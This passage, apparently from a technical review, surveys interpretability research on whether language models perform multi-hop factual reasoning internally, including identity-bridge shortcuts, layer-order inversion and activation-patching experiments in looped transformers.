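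Yang's group applied a stricter filter in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024). They built a test set called SOCRATES by removing questions whose entities occur together in text and excluding other possible shortcuts. Models still answered some types of question well, but their success varied greatly by type. The models did far better when they could write out the intermediate step. Their success without writing it out was low enough that the researchers didn't test questions with more than two hops.

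If two entities never appear together in the training text, the model can't have memorized a sentence that links them. A correct answer to a question that connects them therefore suggests that the model combined two facts. Because this test measures only behavior, it can't show whether the model retrieved one fact and then the other, or at what depth in the network it did so.

A network with one layer can combine facts without retrieving them one after another. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained such a network on single facts and tested it on unseen two-hop questions. Attention in this network gives every token equal weight, so each token adds a fixed set of scores to the possible answers, and the network picks the answer with the highest total. In an example with invented numbers, "Dallas" and "state"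 give Texas the highest total, and adding "capital" gives Austin the highest total.

| Input | Texas | Other states | Austin | Other capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "state" | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| "capital" | −4 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| "Dallas" and "state" | 5 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| All three | 1 | −2 | 3 | 2 |

The network finds Austin without using Texas as an intermediate result. The single point that "Dallas" gives to Austin is enough, even though the network never saw Dallas and Austin together in training.

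That point comes from how the network learns. The training data include examples, called the identity bridge, in which the network repeats a bridge entity, so the input "Texas" must give high scores to both Texas and Austin. The input "Dallas" must also give a high score to Texas. Training favors score tables with few independent patterns, and the simplest solution gives "Dallas" part of the pattern for "Texas", including a preference for Austin. Lin and colleagues prove that, for a large set of entities and one type of first hop, the favored solution answers every unseen two-hop question correctly. Without the identity bridge, the favored solution gets all of them wrong.

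This shortcut forms from separate facts, so removing entities that occur together wouldn't prevent it. A correct answer on a carefully filtered test is still compatible with the voting picture.

The shortcut becomes less reliable when each subject has several possible first hops, because "Dallas" must then support several answers at once. Accuracy fell as the number of first-hop relations rose from one to nine, and it fell similarly in GPT-2 and in 12-layer networks built like Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma. Lin and colleagues conclude that full transformers tend to use the same shortcut. This is weak evidence, since many other methods would also do worse on the harder versions of the task.

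They also fine-tuned pretrained models on single facts, then tested them with prompts that left out the first relation, such as "the novel was born in the city of". For two-hop questions that the models had learned to answer, the correct city became more probable even after these prompts. The models may have linked the novel directly to the city, or they may have treated the prompt as being about the author, which would still involve the first hop.

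### When the last answer appears first

If a model takes one hop at a time, each entity should appear after the one it depends on. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Layer-Order Inversion* that this order doesn't always hold in longer chains. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues in earlier sections.) They tested GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, the dataset on which Csordás and colleagues had found that the depth score didn't rise with the number of hops. The main tests in *Layer-Order Inversion* used only questions for which the model got both the full answer and every separate fact right.

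They also used Patchscopes. For Llama 3 8B, the table gives the average layer where the first bridge entity appeared at the subject of the question and the average layer where the final answer appeared at the last token.

| Questions | Filter | First bridge entity | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | None | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Three hops | None | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Four hops | None | 5.6 | 4.2 |
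| Four hops | Global | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Four hops | Local | 5.9 | 5.1 |

On four-hop questions, the final answer appeared before the first bridge entity on average. Vectors from early layers often produce noisy text, which may mention a common country or city by chance, so Liu and colleagues scored each generated text by its similarity to the question and applied two filters. The global filter removed the lowest-scoring 90 percent of texts in the whole dataset, and the local filter did the same for each question. The answer still came first with either filter, but the global filter reduced the gap from 1.4 layers to 0.2. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity appeared before the answer on four-hop questions, at an average of layer 5.4 compared with layer 9.5.

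They also compared the two entities within individual questions for Llama 3 8B. The answer appeared strictly earlier in 37 percent of two-hop questions, 46 percent of three-hop questions and 70 percent of four-hop questions. The four-hop figure covers only the 116 of 275 questions in which Patchscopes could read both entities. The main text reports no inversion for two-hop questions, but this holds only for the averages.

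The measure is sensitive to chance because a single early success sets an entity's first layer. The procedure of Biran and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues follow, inserts a vector from one layer into each layer of the second prompt and generates three texts each time, which makes 96 texts per source layer in a 32-layer model. If each unrelated text had a 0.1 percent chance of naming the right city, the city would appear somewhere in the first five layers 38 percent of the time. Filtering texts by similarity to the question doesn't reliably remove such accidents, since a text about a random city can resemble a question that asks for a city. Counting how often other cities appear equally early would give a better baseline.

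Even a real inversion would not by itself show that the model answered without the bridge entity. Patchscopes may miss the entity in earlier layers, or the model may hold it at another word in the question. If the subject does first hold the entity at layer 6, an answer that appears at the last token in layer 4 can't have used the entity from there, because the last token can only use information that an earlier layer has written at the subject.

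The early answer may also be a guess that the model later checks. Suppose a question that asks for a capital raises the scores of many well-known capitals at layer 4, including the right one. The model then identifies the country at layer 6 and uses it to choose among the capitals at layer 20. Patchscopes could read the answer at an earlier layer than the bridge entity, the country, even though the final choice depended on the country.

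Liu and colleagues' account allows for both routes. They suggest that early MLPs recall many facts at once, some from the subject and some from the wider context at the end of the question, and that later attention layers select the relevant ones. They describe the chance of a correct answer as a sum over possible routes, including one that goes hop by hop and one that goes directly to the answer. They cite a 2024 experiment by Yao's group in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after the researchers removed the fact needed for the first hop.

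To test whether the early signal at the end of the question affects the answer, the researchers ran each question normally and again with noise added to the subject, then moved one activation at a time from the noisy run into the normal one. In GPT-J, damaging early activations at the last few tokens did more harm than damaging those at the subject, especially on questions with more hops. In Llama 3 8B, it did much less harm than damaging those at the subject.

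The two main pieces of evidence therefore come from different models. Llama 3 has the inverted order, but its early activations at the end of the question have little effect. Those activations have more effect in GPT-J, where the first bridge entity appears before the answer on average. The readings are evidence against the idea that every hop has its own fixed range of layers, but they don't establish whether the final answer depends on the bridge entity.

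### Learning a second hop from scratch

Researchers can rarely rule out that a pretrained model's training text contained a shortcut. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by training an 8-layer transformer on 40,000 random facts about made-up entities. The training data included every fact on its own and many two-hop questions, but 5 percent of the facts never appeared in a two-hop question.

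After long training, the network could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in other two-hop questions, even when the first fact was one of the 5 percent. When the second fact was one of the 5 percent, accuracy stayed near chance, although the network had learned both facts separately.

The logit lens showed that the bridge entity had become highly probable at the position of the first relation by layer 5. After that layer, the final answer became more probable at the position of the second relation.

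To test whether the network used the bridge entity, Zhang and colleagues replaced the entity's layer-5 vector with one for the same entity from a different fact. They also replaced the vector at the second relation with one from a question that had a different answer, so the right answer couldn't already be there. Late in training, the network still answered correctly, so it could compute the second hop from the substituted vector. Performance dropped when they instead added noise to the bridge entity's vector. During training, the replacements succeeded more often as accuracy on new two-hop questions rose.

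The same transition layer also explains the failures. When a fact appears in training only by itself, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it to the output, so the upper layers never learn to look it up. In a two-hop question, the second lookup has to happen in those upper layers, where the fact isn't available. Biran and colleagues had proposed this kind of failure for large models.

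A change to the architecture supports this explanation. When the upper four layers shared their weights with the lower four, the network could use the same facts in both halves. Accuracy rose from near chance to 97 percent when only the second fact was one of the 5 percent, and to 84 percent when both were. The network still had eight successive layers, so extra depth can't explain the improvement. On real facts written in ordinary language, a network with shared weights reached 79 and 66 percent.

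The replacements support the claim that later steps depend on earlier ones, and the logit lens shows that the steps occur in order. After an early phase of memorisation, the transition stayed at layer 5, so the hops have a fixed position in this network. That position limits which facts the network can combine.

### Ten hops in a loop

Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) tested long chains most thoroughly, in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* They studied networks that run the same four layers several times. Each question gave a starting entity and a list of relations, and the network had to find the final entity using facts stored in its weights. The training targets included only the final entity, not the intermediate ones.

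Linear probes could read the intermediate entities in the order of the chain. Massoli and colleagues then intervened on ten-hop questions. They took the last entity that the probes could read confidently and replaced it with an entity from a second question. The second question started from a different entity but had the same remaining relations, so a network that used the replacement should give the second question's answer.

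They replaced only the part of the vector that represents the entity, at one position:

h′ = h + P(h_donor − h)

Here P keeps only the directions that the probe uses to tell entities apart. Intervening at the start of any of the first five loops made the network give the donor's answer in 79 to 99 percent of cases.

As the previous section showed, a replacement in a learned direction can change the output for the wrong reason, so the experiment needs controls. From the second loop onwards, replacements in random directions of the same size succeeded 67 to 82 percentage points less often than those in learned directions. In the first loop, random replacements produced the donor's answer in 51 percent of cases, so the result there is weaker evidence. When the donor had reached the same entity through a different relation, the network still gave its original answer in more than 99 percent of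 cases. Later steps therefore used the identity of the entity, largely regardless of how the network had found it.

The change also spread along the chain. After one more loop, the next two entities had changed to match the donor in 81 to 98 percent of cases. The third had changed in 31 to 71 percent, and the fourth was almost unaffected. For interventions in the first four loops, the donor's answer hardly ever appeared before the end of the fifth loop, so it is unlikely that the replacement simply inserted the final answer.

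This is strong evidence for both dependence and order, but it doesn't show that each hop takes one loop, since a single loop through the four layers can carry a change across two or three hops. The depth each hop needs also depends on training. One network, always trained with six loops, needed four loops to reach 80 percent accuracy on six-hop chains and six loops on twelve-hop chains. Another, trained on longer chains with a varying number of loops, reached the same accuracy with two loops on six-hop chains and five on twelve-hop chains.

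Both networks used more depth for longer chains, a pattern Csordás and colleagues didn't find in pretrained models. But the two networks had a vocabulary of only 217 tokens, were trained directly on long chains, and could reuse every stored fact in each loop.
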